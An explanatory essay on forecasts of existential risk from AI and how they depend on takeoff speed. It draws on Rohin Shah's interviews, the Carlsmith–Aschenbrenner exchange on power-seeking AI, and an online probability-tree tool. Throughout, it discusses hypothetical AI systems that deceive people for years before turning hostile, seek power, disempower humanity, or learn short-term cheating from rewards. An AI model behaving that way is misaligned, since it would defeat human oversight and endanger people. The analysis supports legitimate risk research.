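Few people have published both a total risk estimate and an estimate of how it would change if takeoff were sudden. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave both in August 2019 in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from people concerned about the long-term future.

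His main reason was that AI would improve gradually. Weaker systems would fail without causing extinction, and researchers would then fix the underlying problem instead of patching the symptom. His example was fairness, which became a large research field after people noticed AI systems treating some groups unfairly. He also thought that an AI that caused extinction would almost certainly have deceived people first, and he would be surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system trying to do the same.

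Shah called slow takeoff "definitely a crux". He put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more if the best AI instead went from below human level to 10,000 times as capable as a human in a week. He trusted this number even less than his others because he could hardly picture such a world.

Shah did not say how likely he thought such a jump was, but his estimates imply a probability of at most about 14% (10 ÷ 70), since a jump with a 70% risk would otherwise add more than 10% to the total by itself. If he gave a jump a 5% chance, it accounted for 3.5 of his 10 percentage points, or 35% of the total, and the risk without a jump was about 7%. If he gave it a 10% chance, it accounted for 7 points, or 70% of the total, and the risk without a jump was about 3%. If he had then come to think a jump was as likely as not, his total would have risen from 10% to about 38% in the first case and 37% in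 the second.

These results are only as reliable as the estimates they use. Bergal, one of the interviewers, wrote a post about the interview, and Shah commented there that on another occasion he might have said 80% or 95% instead of 90%. The upper limit on the probability of a jump would then be 29% or 7%, respectively.

Shah's 70% also applies only to a discontinuity. He told AI Impacts that if AI went from twice human ability to three times and then four times, he would call that gradual even if it happened quickly. He would worry if the best available system had twice human ability for months, and then someone suddenly deployed one with 10,000 times human ability. Combining his 70% with another forecaster's probability of a takeoff lasting months would therefore overstate the risk he had in mind.

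Shah's 10% covers only some AI catastrophes too, since it leaves out deliberate misuse and any slow loss of control in which AI never works against people. He said in the interview that he kept forgetting the scenario in which AI slowly replaces humans, though it still seemed "totally possible" to him.

Under Bergal's post, a reader asked about these other dangers. Shah leaned towards thinking things would go well if everyone had a superintelligent assistant that was really trying to help, but was much less certain of this. He argued that competition had been selecting among people and institutions for a very long time without causing an existential catastrophe. AI might speed up change too much for people to adapt. This did not happen in the Industrial Revolution, but factories then still needed workers.

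Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, still expected smooth progress in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025 and published in 2026. He defined it more exactly this time, as capability rising smoothly with the computing power and labour that go into AI. If AI systems start doing the research, the supply of labour could grow enormously, and progress could then be very fast in calendar time. He thought an intelligence explosion would probably take years rather than months, partly because the first systems able to automate AI research might cost more to run than human researchers.

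Shah told Wiblin in an interview that he thought an unexpected jump in capability in the next model was pretty unlikely. But he thought a model's tendency to misbehave could change a great deal from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects. This danger could arise suddenly without a jump in capability, so it belongs in both *r*(slow) and *r*(fast).

Shah also gave 80,000 Hours a different main reason for optimism. He said he knew of no compelling argument that AI would develop catastrophic goals by default. Companies reward models for their results on tasks that last perhaps a week or a month, and he thought this was more likely to teach short-term cheating than an ambition to take over the world. This argument doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, so if his optimism now rests mostly on it, his total risk estimate should be less sensitive to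 takeoff speed than it was in 2019. However, he also said that seeing problems in advance would help.

*My p(doom) is 17.42%*, a recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses expectations about speed in a similar way. It gives developers a 30% chance of identifying and stopping a rogue superintelligence in time. The writer had become more hopeful about this over the past year because the dangers now seemed more likely to emerge continuously than all at once. If the total risk is proportional to the 70% chance of failing to stop it, raising the 30% to 40%, a fairly large change, would lower the total by only 2.5 points, from 17.4% to 14.9%.

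### Whether the risk requires a sudden jump

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith and one of his reviewers, Aschenbrenner, disagreed about whether AI could disempower humanity without a sudden jump in capability. Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He got this estimate by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) gave his own probabilities for the same steps and got a total about a tenth as large.

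| Step | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 25% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% | 65% |
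| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 20% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% |
| All six steps | about 5% | about 0.5% |

Aschenbrenner thought the argument for doom relied on either "foom", a very rapid takeoff, or long-run, correlated deception, in which many AI systems behave well for years while people give them more and more control, and then all turn out to be hostile. If neither held, he expected society to restrain a dangerous AI as it restrains dangerous people, companies and countries. Governments could set other AI systems against it, stop shipments of computing hardware or bomb its data centres. He found it implausible, for example, that the American and Chinese militaries would both hand control to systems that failed in the same way.

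Carlsmith replied that his argument required neither foom nor a single dominant system. People compete with each other and no one person rules the world, but chimpanzees have no say in what humans do. Similarly, several powerful AI systems might hold one another in check while humans could no longer compete with any of them. He also saw an obvious reason why many systems might fail together. If nobody has worked out how to align them, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

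The chimpanzee comparison is a reply to the claim that rivalry among AI systems would be enough to protect people. It doesn't show that humans would fall that far behind, and Carlsmith thought he and Aschenbrenner probably disagreed most about whether they would. Carlsmith agreed that speed mattered to some extent. He thought a faster escalation could undermine people's ability to correct mistakes, and he took some comfort from the bargaining he expected between humans and weaker AI systems in a slower takeoff. In terms of the formula, Carlsmith's *r*(slow) is a substantial fraction of his *r*(fast), while Aschenbrenner's *r*(slow) is close to zero unless AI systems deceive people for years.

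Aschenbrenner's total could therefore change greatly with *q*. He wrote that if somebody in a garage could suddenly build such an AI in a world like today's, "we are doomed". Taken literally, that puts *r*(fast) near 100%, so his 0.5% total implies at most a 0.5% chance of such an event by 2070. If he raised that chance to 10%, his total would rise to at least 10%, twenty times as high. Carlsmith called the garage example a straw man, and a less extreme takeoff would presumably carry less risk. But Aschenbrenner said that research on how likely foom and correlated deception are could substantially change his estimate.

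Disagreement about takeoff explains only part of the gap between Aschenbrenner's 0.5% and Carlsmith's 5%. They differ most on the first step, which is when such AI will exist. With Carlsmith's 65% for that step, Aschenbrenner's total would be about 1.3%. His 50% for the last step also reflects a belief that AI might have values as good as people's or better, which has little to do with speed. But he thought people would stop any obviously hostile system, so the systems that gained control would mostly be only slightly misaligned. That argument would fail if a takeover were too fast for anyone to respond.

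### The AI Safety Camp probability tree

In 2026, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, published an online tool that breaks a total risk into branches. As Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains, a user first chooses an outcome and a period, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years. The tree then divides possible futures at four points:

- AI makes the catastrophe more likely, or it doesn't.
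- If AI does, most of the danger comes from a single AI or from several.
- If it comes from a single AI, that AI has an internal model of the danger or lacks one, like a simple missile detector that a nuclear power has trusted to trigger retaliation.
- If the AI has such a model, it expects the catastrophe or causes it by mistake.

The user enters a probability for each branch and a risk of catastrophe at the end of each. The tool multiplies these along every path and adds the results, which is the formula for *T* extended to more than two cases. The tool comes with preset figures for well-known people, but these aren't evidence of what anyone believes. An AI system generated them from public statements, and the people have not endorsed them.

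The tool's sensitivity analysis is the derivative of the total with respect to each number the user has entered, meaning how fast the total changes as that number changes. In the takeoff formula, the three derivatives are:

- for *q*: *r*(fast) − *r*(slow) = 0.5
- for *r*(fast): *q* = 0.2
- for *r*(slow): 1 − *q* = 0.8

The values on the right are for the researcher with a total of 20%. If she raised *r*(slow) by ten points, her total would rise by eight points, while the same increase in *r*(fast) would add two. Most of her risk comes from fast takeoff, but her total is four times as sensitive to *r*(slow) as to *r*(fast) because she thinks a slow takeoff is four times as likely.

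The same reasoning can reveal a probability that someone hasn't stated. Herrington describes a user who raises the risk in the branch with several AIs from 10% to 15% and sees the total rise by 2.2 percentage points. The user must therefore have given that branch a probability of 44% (2.2 ÷ 5).

Comparing derivatives can be misleading because a one-point change may not be equally plausible for every number. Suppose the researcher is fairly sure that *r*(slow) is between 5% and 15%, but thinks *q* could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Across those ranges, *r*(slow) moves her total only between 16% and 24%, while *q* moves it between 15% and 35%. Better evidence about takeoff speed would then narrow her estimate of the total more, even though the derivative for *q* is smaller. The tool lets users enter ranges and estimates how much their overall uncertainty would shrink if they became more certain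 about one number.

The tree has no branch for takeoff speed. One commenter objected, and thought that whether the AI had a model of the danger was basically irrelevant compared with takeoff speed. One of the tree's makers replied that users could change the period the estimate covers, but that setting controls how soon a catastrophe has to happen to be counted, not how long takeoff lasts. Another commenter thought takeoff speed was worth considering but less important than the difficulty of alignment and the chance of a strong treaty banning dangerous AI.

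Users can still allow for takeoff speed by averaging over it when they fill in the other numbers. But their belief about takeoff speed then affects several entries, so the derivative with respect to any one entry doesn't show its full effect. Suppose the same researcher fills in the part of the tree for futures in which AI raises the danger. She thinks a fast takeoff has an 80% chance of making a single AI the main danger, and she puts the risk at 65% if it does and 40% if there are several. For a slow takeoff, she puts the chance of a single main AI at 20% and the corresponding risks at 30% and 5%. These numbers give the same overall risks as before, 60% for a fast takeoff and 10% for a slow one. The table shows her entries in the tree when *q* is 20% and when it is 50%.

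| Entry in the tree | *q* = 20% | *q* = 50% | Total if only this entry changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single AI is the main danger | 32% | 50% | 27% |
| Risk if it is | 47.5% | 58% | 23% |
| Risk if there are several AIs | 7% | 12% | 23% |

Changing all three entries together raises her total from 20% to 35%. Changing them one at a time raises it by 7, 3 and 3 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the separate changes would conclude that none of the entries matters much, and would miss that all three depend on her belief about speed.

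### What remains if one route is removed

If a fast takeover happens first, it pre-empts any gradual catastrophe. Let *a* be the probability of a fast takeover and *h* the probability of a gradual catastrophe if no takeover happens. The total is then:

*T* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

Critch put 35% on losing control of an early AGI and 50% on a later, gradual handover. The 50% covers only futures that escape the early danger, which make up 65% of the total, so *h*, the chance of a gradual handover in those futures, is 50 ÷ 65, or 77%. If people made the early loss of control impossible and *h* stayed the same, Critch's total would fall only from 85% to 77%, because 27 of the 35 points removed would shift to the gradual handover. Removing the gradual route instead would leave 35%.

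Removing the earlier route lowers the total by 8 points and removing the later one lowers it by 50, a much larger difference than the one between 35% and 50%. This is because Critch thinks humanity would probably not survive even if it got through the early danger. For someone who put *h* at 10% and kept *a* at 35%, preventing a takeover would lower the total by 31.5 points, from 41.5% to 10%.

For small risks, pre-emption hardly matters. Multiplying out the formula gives *T* = *a* + *h* − *ah*. If *a* is 2% and *h* is 3%, the last term is 0.06%, so the total is 4.94% instead of 5%. People with low totals can add the two risks, and removing either route lowers their total by almost exactly the probability they gave it.

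For Christiano, the same calculation compares AI takeover of any speed, which he put at 22%, with other kinds of catastrophe, which he put at 24%. If takeover comes first, *h* is 24 ÷ 78, or 31%. Removing takeover would therefore lower his total from 46% to about 31%, and removing the other catastrophes would lower it to 22%.

The assumption that takeover comes first is doubtful for Christiano, because a war or an engineered pandemic could easily happen before it. If the other catastrophes always came first, preventing takeover would leave a 24% risk, and preventing the others would leave 29% (22 ÷ 76). Preventing takeover would therefore leave a total risk of 24% to 31% on his estimates, depending on the order. The assumption is more reasonable for Critch, since he expects most of the danger from a sudden loss of control to come first.

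Keeping *h* fixed is harder to justify, because the futures in which a takeover would have happened may differ from the rest. If they tend to have careless companies and weak governments, humanity might also be more likely to lose control gradually in them. If the chance of a gradual catastrophe were 90% in those futures and 77% in the others, removing takeover would lower Critch's total only to 81.5% (0.35 × 90% + 50%). If the chance in those futures were only 50%, the total would fall to 67.5%.

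The method of preventing a takeover could also change the gradual risk in every future. If the ban on uncontrolled intelligence explosions that Critch favours also slowed the replacement of workers and gave governments time to adapt, *h* might fall from 77% to 50%, and his total would also fall to 50%. A technical method that made powerful AI obedient might instead lead companies to automate sooner and more completely. If that raised *h* to 85%, the total would still be 85% even if people prevented every sudden takeover.
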